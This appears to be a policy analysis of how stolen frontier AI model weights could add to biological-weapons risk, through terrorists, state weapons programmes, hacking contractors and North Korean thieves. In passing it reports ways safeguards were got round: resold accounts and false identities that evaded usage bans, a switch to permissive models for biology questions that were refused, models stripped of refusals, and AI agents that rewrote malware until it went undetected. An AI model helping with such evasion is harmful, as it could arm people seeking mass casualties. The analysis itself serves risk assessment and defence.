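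Test scores can't show how far newer models have closed the gap. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) reports that some models had beaten experts on virology tests by March 2025. Novices who used the leading models that summer still gained little in the laboratory. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* adds that models quickly reach top scores on the public tests, which then can't distinguish a good model from a much better one. The laboratory trials are therefore best read as a lower bound on what a newly stolen frontier model could add.

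### How terrorists use AI so far

In July 2026, the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. It graded nearly 2,500 answers to requests for help that terrorists could use, and found that about a third gave meaningful help. The testers used no jailbreaks and asked no follow-up questions, so a persistent user would probably get more. The models fulfilled 17 per cent of requests when the testers stated an intention to do harm, and 42 per cent when they gave research as the reason.

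Two models in the sample, whose refusals someone had deliberately removed, fulfilled 89 and 100 per cent of the requests. A stolen model without safeguards would probably comply about as often, so its value to a terrorist would depend mainly on the quality of its answers. The pilot shows less about quality, because most of its requests did not concern biological or chemical weapons and nobody had to carry out the advice.

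Real attackers have also used AI. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which people got practical help from AI, linked to more than 70 deaths. Former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram have described using it to plan attacks and design explosives. These cases are evidence that some people are willing to use AI for violence, but the violence is mostly familiar. The recorded cases average about two deaths each, which is far from mass killing, and some of the attacks would have happened without AI.

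*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that AI has so far made terrorists more efficient without giving them fundamentally new abilities. Terrorists usually prefer tools that are cheap, reliable and simple, and they rarely work at the frontier of science. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* likewise expects the effects to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Tech Against Terrorism accepts much of this reasoning but points out that an open-weight model without refusals is also cheap, simple and hard to detect. That is a good reply about everyday terrorism, but it applies less to stolen frontier weights, which are harder to obtain and need far more computing power than most people have.

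### Too few willing people, or too little skill?

There may have been few attacks because hardly anyone wants to kill on this scale, in which case a better model would help few people do it. But if plenty of people want to and lack the ability, a better model could be disastrous.

Righetti's assumptions imply that very few people would try. At current rates, all 220 million people in the table would make only two or three attempts a year worldwide, where an attempt means at least a month of work towards a virus weapon. Some plotters switched to bombs, which also suggests that many terrorists care more about carrying out an attack than about which weapon they use. Easier access to biology may change little for them, because guns and vehicles would still be easier.

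The argument that lack of skill is the main limit is strongest for the few who do try. *Dark Speculation* (2025) attributes to the analyst Holden Karnofsky the argument that the people who could make a biological weapon and the people who want to use one hardly overlap, and that AI could give the second group the skills of the first. Aum fits this description well, since its biological attacks failed even though it had the money, the time and the wish to kill. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a similar group with AI could do far more damage. That is plausible, although a model would not necessarily have made the cult less careless or less easily distracted.

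The two explanations also overlap, because people are less likely to attempt something if they expect to fail. Aum's leader eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. If AI made biological weapons look achievable, more people might try. Righetti allows for this by doubling the rate of attempts among people without biology doctorates, but nobody has good data on the size of the effect.

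Few people attempt mass killing, most likely because few want to, and those who try most likely fail because they lack the skill. A model would mainly help with skill. The danger would then grow from a low base, roughly in proportion to how much the model raised the chance of success.

How much a theft adds depends on how many of these people get the model. Righetti's sevenfold increase applies only if anyone in the three groups could use the AI. A stolen copy passed privately to one group would raise only that group's chance of success. That would matter greatly if the group resembled Aum, but very little if it had no serious interest in biology. Publishing the weights would come much closer to Righetti's scenario, because the two or three people who try each year could get the model without knowing the thief.

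## Would a state that stole a model use it this way or hand it over?

A government with a stolen model could deliberately cause mass killing by using the model in its own weapons programme or by giving it to a group that wants to kill. Both would compete with uses that most governments would value more.

### What a state wants from a stolen model

A state probably wouldn't steal a model mainly for money. Banerjee doubts that a state could profit from selling public access to a stolen model. Russia, for example, has too few chips to compete with OpenAI on price, and OpenAI could respond by releasing a better model. Another government might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but Banerjee is unsure that it would be worth that much. The weights also contain little information about how the developer trained the model.

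An unreleased model is more valuable to steal. Banerjee imagines one that makes AI research five times as fast, which a lagging country could use in its own research to catch up. Anthropic already keeps a model, known only as Model 2, for internal use. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 found the cause of 62.8 per cent of a set of hard research problems that the company's staff had already solved, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. He thinks the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad.

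A state that steals a model to get ahead in AI research has good reason to keep it to itself, because it would lose its advantage if rivals got the same model. Banerjee adds that a thief might have only one chance to steal a model, because the developer would tighten security after discovering the theft, though Banerjee would not be surprised if a thief had many chances.

The way state-linked users have used Claude gives some idea of what else governments want from AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Whenever security software detected one of the group's hacking tools, the group's AI agents rewrote the tool until it went undetected. Units linked to Iran's security agencies built systems for profiling Iranians. A China-based military researcher wrote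 software that ranks which air defences to jam or suppress first, then changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on the service's own computers with a local model, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account. A government that stole a frontier model would have the same independence from the developer, with a much better model.

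Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it can only describe users it caught, so the cases are a poor guide to how often states do each thing. But they show that a spy agency would have many uses for a stolen model without asking it about viruses.

Some state scientists do ask about viruses. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have helped with weapons as well as medicine. In one case from May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The scientists planned to do the work at a military research institute.

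The request came from a platform that sold Claude access to dozens of life scientists in countries Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developer then changed it to use more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse. In another case, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application about how poxviruses evade the immune system, which took about an hour.

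Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company's head of threat intelligence said it did not know whether the chikungunya work "was meant to be weaponised". Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the cases before publication, called the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". The published evidence doesn't establish that, but it doesn't rule it out, and the scientists themselves might not know whether their work was meant for weapons. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

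The cases are better evidence of demand than of intent. Scientists at state institutions want American frontier models badly enough to hide who they are, and the classifiers do hinder them. One researcher working on bird flu could use only Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. If that researcher's government had stolen a frontier model, the researcher would have faced no classifier and needed no false identity.

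### Do states still make biological weapons?

Governments have committed mass murder with chemical weapons. Iraq's government killed thousands of Kurds with gas at Halabja in 1988, and Syria's used sarin near Damascus in 2013. But both used agents that chemists had known for decades, so a model would have made little difference.

States have rarely used biological weapons. Japan's army spread plague in China during the Second World War, and no government is known to have done anything similar since. But many states have made such weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling them, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

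The US government suspects that other states are breaking the treaty now. The State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) has separate findings on China, North Korea, Iran and Russia under the treaty. In recent editions, the department has assessed that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, but its accusations against China and Iran are more guarded. According to a summary in The Washington Times (2025), China's military continued in 2024 to research toxins with possible military uses, and used AI in the work.

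The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) explains that the US intelligence agencies also have to agree to the department's findings. In their own 2026 threat assessment, the agencies judged that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical programmes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives this as a reason for blocking so many biology questions, since frontier models could speed up those programmes.

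These are one government's accusations against its rivals, and most of the evidence is secret. The same agencies were confident in 2002 that Iraq had biological weapons, and it had none. But they and other Western agencies underestimated the scale of the Soviet programme until its scientists began to defect in 1989. At least one or two of the four countries probably do have an offensive programme, and all four have capable hackers.

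A stolen model is now more useful to such a programme than it would have been at the start of the year. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups make novel weapons. By August the company described Fable 5 as better than experts at some highly complex biological tasks and able to give a malicious user abilities unavailable anywhere else.

Anthropic still considers its models to be below its threshold for novel weapons, but it has changed the threshold. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the people concerned, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may provide significant uplift without meeting the new threshold, The Next Web reports. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, Anthropic later reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos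 5.1, relying heavily on tests run by people. The old wording is more useful for judging theft by a state, because a state programme already has experts and would benefit from a model that merely helped them.

### Anthropic's estimate for novel weapons

According to Anthropic's February report, a novel weapon could cause a catastrophe only if three things happened: a well-resourced group tried to design an unprecedentedly dangerous weapon, the group succeeded, and someone released the weapon, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic called each step plausible and the whole sequence highly unlikely, but gave no probabilities.

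The August report added them, according to Mowshowitz. The chances of success refer to making something much worse than Covid-19, and the chances of release apply to a weapon that already exists. Multiplying the three gives the risk from a single actor:

| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| An actor attempts it | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Someone releases the weapon within a decade | 5% | 20% |
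| All three, for one actor | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Anthropic's total per decade | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Number of actors this implies | 10 | 10 |

The totals are ten times the single-actor figures at both ends of the range, so Anthropic seems to have assumed about ten possible actors. Ten is reasonable if the actors are states with serious biological research and some reason to misuse it, but it would be too low if AI made such projects possible for many smaller groups.

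Mowshowitz thinks the estimate is too low at almost every step. Anthropic argues that a catastrophe would require several unlikely events, but there are only three. The first may already have happened, because Anthropic itself cites credible evidence that secret programmes exist. If four states were certain to make an attempt and Anthropic's other figures were right, the risk per decade would be between 1 in 500 and about 1 in 12.

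That calculation probably overstates the danger, because a state can have an offensive programme without trying to make something worse than Covid-19. Armies generally want weapons whose effects they can confine to the target, and a pandemic would reach the attacker's own population. A programme that makes toxins or anthrax would not count as an attempt in Anthropic's sense. But the Soviet Union prepared smallpox as a weapon, so at least one major power was willing to make a contagious one.

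Mowshowitz also objects that the steps are not independent. A state is more likely to try if it expects to succeed, and a better model raises that expectation. A state can also try more than once. A government that steals a frontier model might start a project it had previously thought hopeless. Anthropic's 1 to 10 per cent chance of an attempt would be out of date as soon as the theft succeeded.

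Mowshowitz disagrees most strongly with the estimated chance of release, calling 5 to 20 per cent per decade "crazy low", especially for accidents. The best-known accident is the escape of anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, which killed at least 66 people. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, but an engineered pandemic virus would. The risk also accumulates for as long as the weapon exists. At 10 per cent per decade, a weapon kept for 30 years has a 27 per cent chance of release.

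Even Anthropic's own figures are less reassuring than they look, because the range is so wide that the high end matters far more than the low end. If 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 were equally likely, the average risk would be about 1 in 100 per decade. Anthropic also estimates that a 1 per cent yearly chance of another Covid-19 would mean expected damage of hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Its high figure for novel weapons is 0.2 per cent a year, but it expects such weapons to do at least ten times as much damage as Covid-19, so the expected loss would be at least twice as large. Mowshowitz considers 2 per cent per decade a very important risk and suspects the true figure is higher.

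This is the total danger from novel weapons, and most of it would exist without any theft. A stolen model would add to it mainly by making success more likely. Suppose a state is already trying, and a stolen model doubles its chance of success from 3 to 6 per cent. If the chance of release is 10 per cent per decade, the theft adds 0.3 percentage points, or about 1 in 330. It adds less if the state could have obtained similar help from an open-weight model, and nothing if the spies never share the model with the weapons scientists, which is possible because both groups work in great secrecy.

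### The argument that states will not arm terrorists

A state could also deliberately give a stolen model to terrorists. The best-developed argument that states are unlikely to do this comes from work on nuclear weapons. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that a state arming terrorists this way could not count on staying anonymous, so it could not count on destroying an enemy without suffering retaliation.

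The victim would first have to identify the terrorists. Lieber and Press examined a decade of attacks and found that investigators usually identified those responsible when many people died. Investigators did so for 97 per cent of attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally.

The victim would then have to identify the sponsor, which Lieber and Press think would be easy. Few countries sponsor terrorism, and few groups have more than one sponsor. Only one of the sponsors, Pakistan, had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. A leader who understood this would expect the same devastating retaliation for giving terrorists a bomb as for using it directly, and giving it away would leave the leader with less control over the target.

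The 97 per cent figure comes mostly from bombings and shootings, and attacks using disease are harder to investigate. Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene for the salmonella outbreak that the Rajneesh group caused in Oregon, and learned the truth a year later when the guru denounced some of his own followers. The FBI took almost seven years to name its final suspect for the anthrax letters. With some agents, people might not realise there had been an attack. Anthropic points out that a deliberate release of chikungunya would be hard to distinguish from a natural outbreak.

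These examples weaken the argument less than they seem to. Both attacks killed fewer than ten people, so neither would count towards the 97 per cent, and a disease that killed thousands would receive far more scrutiny. Many terrorist groups also want people to know what they did. But a sponsor that wanted secrecy could choose a group able to keep quiet, and we can infer little from past open attacks about how often such a group would be caught.

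Identification does not always lead to severe punishment, either. In 1991 the United States and Britain charged two Libyan agents with the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, which killed 270 people. Libya faced UN sanctions and later paid compensation, but nobody invaded. Afghanistan's Taliban government had only sheltered al-Qaeda, yet the United States and its allies drove it from power within about three months of the September 2001 attacks. A government considering helping terrorists kill thousands of Americans would have to give the Afghan precedent more weight than the Libyan one.

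Deterrence also requires that leaders have something to lose and that they control their officials. It would do little to restrain a collapsing regime or an officer acting alone.

### What sponsors have actually handed over

States have supplied armed groups with large quantities of conventional weapons. Between 1985 and 1987 Libya sent several shiploads of arms to the IRA, the Irish republican armed group, including large amounts of the plastic explosive Semtex. French customs stopped the last ship, the *Eksund*, with more than 100 tonnes on board. Iran has armed Hezbollah in Lebanon since the 1980s and has supplied the Houthis in Yemen with missiles and drones, along with the knowledge to build their own.

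The sponsors often did little to hide their role, and their victims usually put up with it. When the Houthis claimed a damaging attack on Saudi oil facilities in September 2019, Saudi Arabia and the United States blamed Iran, but neither bombed Iran in response. Iran could reasonably conclude that arming its allies was safe as long as the weapons were conventional.

No sponsor is known to have given such a group a biological weapon or a usable stock of chemical weapons, although some had the opportunity. Syria, another of Hezbollah's backers, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients when it gave up its arsenal in 2013, but no transfer to Hezbollah has come to light. Sponsors supply what helps their allies fight but withhold what might bring ruin on themselves, which fits Lieber and Press's argument. The evidence is limited, since there have been only a few such sponsors.

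A model does not fall clearly on either side of that line. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, including a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Volz identifies the group as the Houthis. They ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. When a test of a guided rocket apparently failed, they asked Claude within hours to explain why.

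So one of Iran's allies already has an ordinary military use for a frontier model. If Iran had a stolen one, it might see giving it to the Houthis for missile work as an extension of giving them missiles. But a model that writes guidance software can also answer questions about viruses once someone has removed its refusals. A government could therefore hand over the means of making a biological weapon while thinking it was only helping with engineering.

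### Does the same deterrent protect model weights?

A state that gives away a nuclear bomb loses a scarce and expensive weapon, but a state that shares stolen weights keeps its own copy and spends almost nothing making another. That removes one reason not to share, but not fear of retaliation, which is the main reason in Lieber and Press's argument. Sharing also puts the secrecy of the theft at risk, because any recipient might lose the files or boast about them, and the developer could then discover the theft.

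Tracing a model is harder than tracing a bomb. A nuclear explosion leaves debris that scientists can compare with known materials, and few countries make those materials, but a virus made with a model's advice contains no sign of the model. Investigators might find the weights on a captured computer, and the developer could confirm that the model was its own, but the file would not show who stole it or how many people had it along the way. If several states and a few criminals might all have had the model, each could blame the others.

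But retaliation may not depend on tracing the model. If Hezbollah carried out a biological attack, suspicion would fall on Iran whether or not anyone found the software. In its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised to hold accountable any state that helps terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, including by "providing expertise". Giving terrorists a capable model without safeguards would arguably count as providing expertise.

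The deterrent is therefore strongest when a state helps a group it is known to support. It is weaker when the group has no known link to the state, as with a doomsday cult on another continent, but the state has little influence over such a group and no obvious reason to help it. A government that wanted a deniable attack would have to rely on strangers to choose the right target, do difficult laboratory work and never reveal where they got the model.

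A state that gave a stolen model to terrorists could not take it back. Unlike a bomb, which works only once, the model could be used repeatedly and passed to others, including the state's own enemies. If the terrorists used it to start a pandemic, the disease could reach the state's own population. That danger should deter governments most from helping with the attacks that could kill the most people. It would not deter them from helping with a toxin or a nerve agent, which stays closer to where it is released.

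A state therefore seems very unlikely to hand over a stolen model deliberately for mass killing, and less likely to do so than to use the model in its own weapons programme. This reasoning is less convincing for a state that sells weapons for cash, as North Korea does, because a seller may care little about what the buyer wants. It also does not apply when a state shares a model for some other purpose, because leaders cannot be deterred by a danger they have not noticed. For example, a state could give a model to an ally for missile work, or to its own AI companies, which might publish it.

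A sponsor that noticed the danger could help an ally without handing over the weights. It could run the model on its own computers, give the ally an account with the same kinds of checks that AI companies use, and close the account if relations worsened. The ally would not need its own data centre. For missile software, this would work about as well as a private copy, provided the ally had a reliable internet connection and was willing to let the sponsor read everything it typed.

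## Leakage through contractors and moonlighting state hackers

A government that decides to keep a stolen model to itself can still lose control of it, because the hackers who took it may not be government employees. China's security agencies hire private companies to break into foreign networks. Russian services have left criminals alone in return for their help. Many of these hackers also steal for their own profit, sometimes from the same victims.

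Governments have practical reasons to tolerate this. China's agencies outsource to save money and to direct far more hackers abroad, Kang and Soo report in *Behind the doors of a Chinese hacking company*. Outsourcing also lets Beijing plausibly deny involvement, according to the FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* (2025).

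### i-Soon and the trade in unwanted secrets

i-Soon, a medium-sized hacking contractor based in Shanghai, failed to protect its own secrets, and in February 2024 someone published more than 570 of its internal files. The security company HarfangLab says popular theories about the culprit include a rival company, foreign hackers and a disgruntled employee.

A year later US prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*, i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of China's intelligence and police ministries and charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Sometimes a bureau asked for a particular target, and sometimes i-Soon chose the victim itself and then looked for a buyer. The charges remain allegations,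 and the defendants were still at large when prosecutors announced them, but the leaked files describe much the same business. SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon* mentions a fee of $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry and employees' complaints about low pay.

A company that hacks first and looks for buyers later ends up with data that nobody ordered. Risky Business' *The I-Soon data leak* describes a chat in which a seller offered data from NATO's secretary general. The buyer had seen a sample and wasn't interested, so the seller, who was short of money, lowered the price. Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, also found signs that i-Soon took more data than its clients had asked for, presumably to sell the surplus to others (*The i-Soon-Leaks*, 2024).

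i-Soon's main customers were Chinese government agencies, but some stolen data went elsewhere. The Record's *US charges Chinese nationals in cyberattacks on Treasury, dissidents and more* quotes the Justice Department as saying that hackers sold information to third parties when Beijing did not want it. Prosecutors also charged two freelancers, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, and said that only some of their customers had connections to the Chinese government or military. At least once, Yin passed stolen data to Zhou, who sold it together with an i-Soon employee. In early 2021 Zhou arranged the sale of documents stolen from an American defence contractor, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions China-based Hacker*. US officials have not said who the private customers were, so there is good reason to think that stolen secrets left the state's control, but no evidence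 that they reached anyone who wanted to kill.

China responded to the leak by making information about government contracts a state secret. That may deter whistleblowers, but it does little to stop contractors from selling what they steal. The trade seems to have continued. The FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a company that was still doing business with units of China's intelligence ministry in June 2026. Its hackers have used freelance brokers to buy and sell access to victims' networks, as well as exploits, which are tools for taking advantage of software flaws.

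### Where a copy could escape

If a ministry hired such a company to steal a frontier model, the hackers would probably first send the weights to a rented server outside China to hide their destination. Anyone who ran that server could copy them, and that might be a subcontractor, since companies like i-Soon use subcontractors for this kind of work. The hackers would then move the weights to their own office and deliver them to the ministry, which would have no reliable way to check whether the company had kept a copy.

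File size would be much less of an obstacle after the original theft. The BfV found that i-Soon offered potential clients 820 gigabytes of data from a Kazakh telecommunications company as a sample. A three-terabyte model is less than four times as large and fits on one portable hard drive.

A failed attempt to sell a stolen model would leak less than a failed attempt to sell stolen documents. i-Soon usually sent clients a sample and supplied the rest if they liked it, so even a failed sale left extra copies of some of the data. A fragment of a model's weights is useless, so the seller would have to run the model and let the buyer ask it questions, and a buyer who declined would get none of the weights. But a small contractor might not have the computers to run the model.

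Managers at the contractor would be best placed to sell a copy because they already know brokers and clients. Ordinary employees have fewer contacts but may need the money more. Prosecutors put the highest price for an inbox at $75,000, while Banerjee tentatively priced a stolen model at $100 million or more. Even a tiny fraction of that would strongly tempt a badly paid hacker.

### Hackers who also steal for themselves

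APT41, also called Winnti, is a group of Chinese hackers who have spied for the state and stolen for themselves. In 2019 the security company FireEye reported that the group had used malware normally reserved for espionage in thefts that seemed to be for personal gain, many of them from video game companies. In 2020 US prosecutors charged five alleged members over attacks on more than 100 companies. The prosecutors said one of the five had told an associate that his closeness to the intelligence ministry would protect him unless something very big happened.

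That boast, if true, suggests that the state tolerates private theft only up to a point. Stealing virtual currency from a game company does the Chinese government little harm, but selling a stolen frontier model would do far more and might well count as something very big. A hacker could still take the chance if the sale seemed unlikely to be discovered.

The best Russian example is the 2014 theft of data on at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. US prosecutors said two officers of the FSB, Russia's main security service, directed and paid criminal hackers to help with it. One of the hackers, Alexsey Belan, was already wanted in the United States. While working for the FSB, he allegedly searched Yahoo users' email for credit card and gift card numbers and used more than 30 million accounts for a spam campaign. Belan had access to the accounts himself, so he didn't have to take anything from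 the FSB. A criminal who stole weights for a security service would likewise have them before the service did.

Some criminals may also get access to secrets without stealing them. In 2019 the US Treasury said that Maksim Yakubets, the leader of a Russian gang that robbed bank accounts, had worked for the FSB and had been applying for a licence to handle classified information. North Korea's hackers also steal money, but mostly on their government's orders, so they are a different problem.

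### How quickly tools spread

Hacking tools often spread from one group to others, and researchers can sometimes date each step. In early 2021 attackers were using four unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email system. Microsoft released a patch on 2 March. ESET (2021), a security company, recorded which groups it saw using the flaws and when:

| Date | Groups |
|---|---|
| From 3 January | Hafnium, the group Microsoft first blamed |
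| 28 February | Tick |
| 1 March | LuckyMouse, Calypso and an unknown group that ESET named Websiic |
| 2 March, hours before the patch | Winnti |
| 3 to 5 March | Tonto Team, Mikroceen, a criminal group mining cryptocurrency, and several others |

Six groups therefore seem to have had the exploit before the patch, and more than ten within three days of it. Nearly all were spies. The count may be slightly too high, because some groups may have taken over back doors that others had installed.

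According to the FBI, LuckyMouse is also one of the names researchers use for the activities of Yin and Zhou, the two freelancers. Such names can cover several teams, so this doesn't prove that the two had the exploit early. Still, people who sold stolen data may well have been among the first to get it.

Nobody has publicly established how the exploit spread. The five later groups attacked before Microsoft released the patch, so they could not have worked out the exploit from it. Hafnium may have found the flaws independently, since its attacks apparently began two days before a researcher at the Taiwanese company DEVCORE reported the flaws to Microsoft. Five more groups are much less likely to have found them independently within three days of one another.

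A leak from Microsoft's partners is one possible explanation. Microsoft gives about 80 organisations advance notice of patches so that they can prepare defences, and about ten of them were Chinese, according to Breaking Defense's *How Did Multiple Threat Groups Know About Exchange Patches Before Release?* (2021). BornCity's *Was there a leak at Microsoft in the Exchange mass hack?* adds that the attackers' code was very similar to sample code Microsoft had sent to partners a week earlier. DEVCORE denied sharing the information, and Microsoft said it had no indication of a leak from inside the company. The hackers might also have shared or sold the exploit among themselves.

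If a partner leaked the Exchange exploit, the case is little evidence about whether state hackers can keep a secret, because Microsoft had already told dozens of outsiders. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws* reports that the same suspicion arose in July 2025, when attacks on SharePoint, another Microsoft product, began hours after some partners received details of a flaw. A second case with the same timing makes a partner leak more plausible for Exchange too, so the Exchange case is weaker evidence about stolen weights than its speed suggests.

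ShadowPad, a valuable private program for controlling hacked computers, is a better comparison because no software company had to warn anyone about it. Only Winnti used it until the end of 2019, but ESET found that at least five other groups had it by March 2021. It therefore spread in about 15 months, although the groups ESET names are all known for espionage rather than ordinary crime.

Two recent sets of iPhone exploits spread further. In 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group tracked one, Coruna, as it passed from a customer of a commercial spyware company to suspected Russian spies and then to criminals operating from China. Google does not know how the later users got it but suspects an active market. *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports that several spyware companies and suspected state groups have used the second, DarkSword, since at least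 November 2025. *DarkSword Malware* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a version leaked onto the internet a week after researchers identified it, and more attackers began to use it. So a capability can pass from spies to criminals in another country within a year, and a leak can then make it available to anyone.

### How far a model resembles an exploit

Exploits spread partly because they stop working once targets are patched. An attacker uses a secret exploit sparingly to avoid exposing it, but has little reason to hold back once a patch is coming. Schneier (2021), in *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack*, calls attacking almost every vulnerable server at that point "a rational strategy for any actor who doesn't care about consequences". No patch can disable a stolen model, so its holder has no such deadline. A contractor might become more willing to sell a copy near the end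 of the model's useful life, but a sale that late would add less danger.

A state would also guard a frontier model more carefully than most of what its contractors steal. The NATO data was on sale because no client wanted it, whereas a government that had ordered the theft of a model would want the model. But a contractor could deliver one copy and secretly keep another to sell. The government's interest mainly makes that second sale more dangerous for the contractor.

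A state would probably assign a theft this important to its most trusted hackers, which is the best reason to think leakage by this route is unlikely. That reason is weaker for China, where freelancers and contractors also attack important targets. US officials link Yin to the 2024 breach of the Treasury. In September 2024, QTFY used previously unknown flaws against three US Department of Energy laboratories. A contractor might also attack an AI company on its own initiative, hoping some bureau would buy what it stole. The government would then have had no chance to choose the thief or set rules for handling the files.

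A contractor who sold a copy would be unlikely to sell it to terrorists. Other agencies, AI companies and criminals have more money and are easier to find, and Chinese contractors depend on a government that treats terrorism as a grave threat. i-Soon boasted of its counterterrorism work when seeking contracts in Xinjiang. The larger danger is a chain of sales in which later sellers know less about where the model came from and care less about who buys it. Coruna's path shows that such chains exist. But a model is harder to pass on than an exploit, because each new owner needs powerful computers to run it.

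The risk differs greatly between services. These signs would help to judge it for a particular one:

| Question | Leakage more likely | Leakage less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Who steals the weights? | Contractors, subcontractors or criminals | Salaried officers in one unit |
| Who chose the target? | The hackers, hoping to find a buyer | National leaders, who want secrecy |
| How do the hackers earn their money? | Payment per target, with low wages | Good, steady pay |
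| How does the state treat private theft? | It ignores crimes against foreigners | It punishes its own hackers for them |
| What happened to the service's earlier tools? | Other groups soon had them | They stayed with one group for years |
| Where does the stolen model run? | On many agencies' and contractors' computers | In one guarded data centre |

A theft by a contractor for one of China's regional bureaus would show several of the warning signs. A theft by Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, would probably show fewer, because its best-known hacking group has no public record of stealing for profit like APT41's. Anthropic found hackers who appear to belong to that group using DarkSword, but this is weak evidence that the SVR leaks, since a service can get tools from others without leaking its own secrets.

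## North Korea as thief, seller and supplier

Of all the states that might steal a frontier model, North Korea is the most likely to sell it. Chinese and Russian hackers who steal for profit mostly do it on the side, but North Korea's hackers do it for their government, which needs foreign currency because sanctions block most of its legal trade. That government has also sold missiles to several countries and helped one of them build a nuclear reactor.

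### Breaking in for money

On 21 February 2025, North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai. According to Recorded Future's *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI*, the hackers had spent months targeting one administrator at the company whose software Bybit used to approve transfers. They then altered the software so that Bybit's staff saw a routine transfer on their screens while approving one that gave the hackers control of the funds.

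The FBI blames the same group, TraderTraitor, for stealing $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, in October 2026 (ABC News, *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance*, 2026). The thieves took most of the money in about 20 minutes (TRM Labs, *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*). Binance is investigating an engineer's compromised laptop.

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, puts North Korea's thefts at about $660 million in 2023, $1.3 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025. TRM Labs, a competitor, counts $7.4 billion in the first ten months of 2026. Without the Binance theft, the 2026 figure would be about $1 billion, so this income depends heavily on a few big successes. The hackers can't spend everything they steal. Currency issuers and others froze nearly $2.7 billion after the Binance theft.

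Hackers this patient could probably get into an AI company, but getting the weights out would be harder. The keys to a cryptocurrency wallet are tiny, and a thief who has them can empty the wallet in minutes. A frontier model's weights could take weeks to copy if the developer limits transfer speeds. North Korea's record is better evidence that it could break in than that it could get the weights out.

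### Employees under false names

North Korea has also sent thousands of people abroad to take remote jobs under false or stolen identities. Conant and Tilley (2025), in *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech*, linked about 130 such identities to more than 6,500 first interviews at over 5,000 companies. At most a tenth of the candidates got any further, but with so many applications that is enough to get some of them hired. Fortune (2025) reports that the security company CrowdStrike counted more than 320 companies that the workers had infiltrated in a year. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives*, reports that Amazon has flagged that many attempts to get jobs there. Amazon's count roughly doubled in a year, though better detection may explain part of the rise.

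Since mid-2023, North Korean workers have interviewed markedly more often at companies that develop or use AI. Conant and Tilley think the workers are simply applying for the growing number of AI jobs. Anthropic's November warning about applicants with false identities fits this pattern, but it does not establish that those applicants were North Korean.

Most of these workers would be bad at stealing model weights. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a large group who used Claude to get and keep technology jobs, and who seemed unable to write code or a professional email without it. About 61 per cent of their use of Claude was for building the visible parts of websites. A leading developer would be unlikely to give someone like this access to its weights. But the worker could pass a login to more skilled colleagues, and Conant and Tilley expect North Korea's espionage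 and ransomware units to use the jobs this way.

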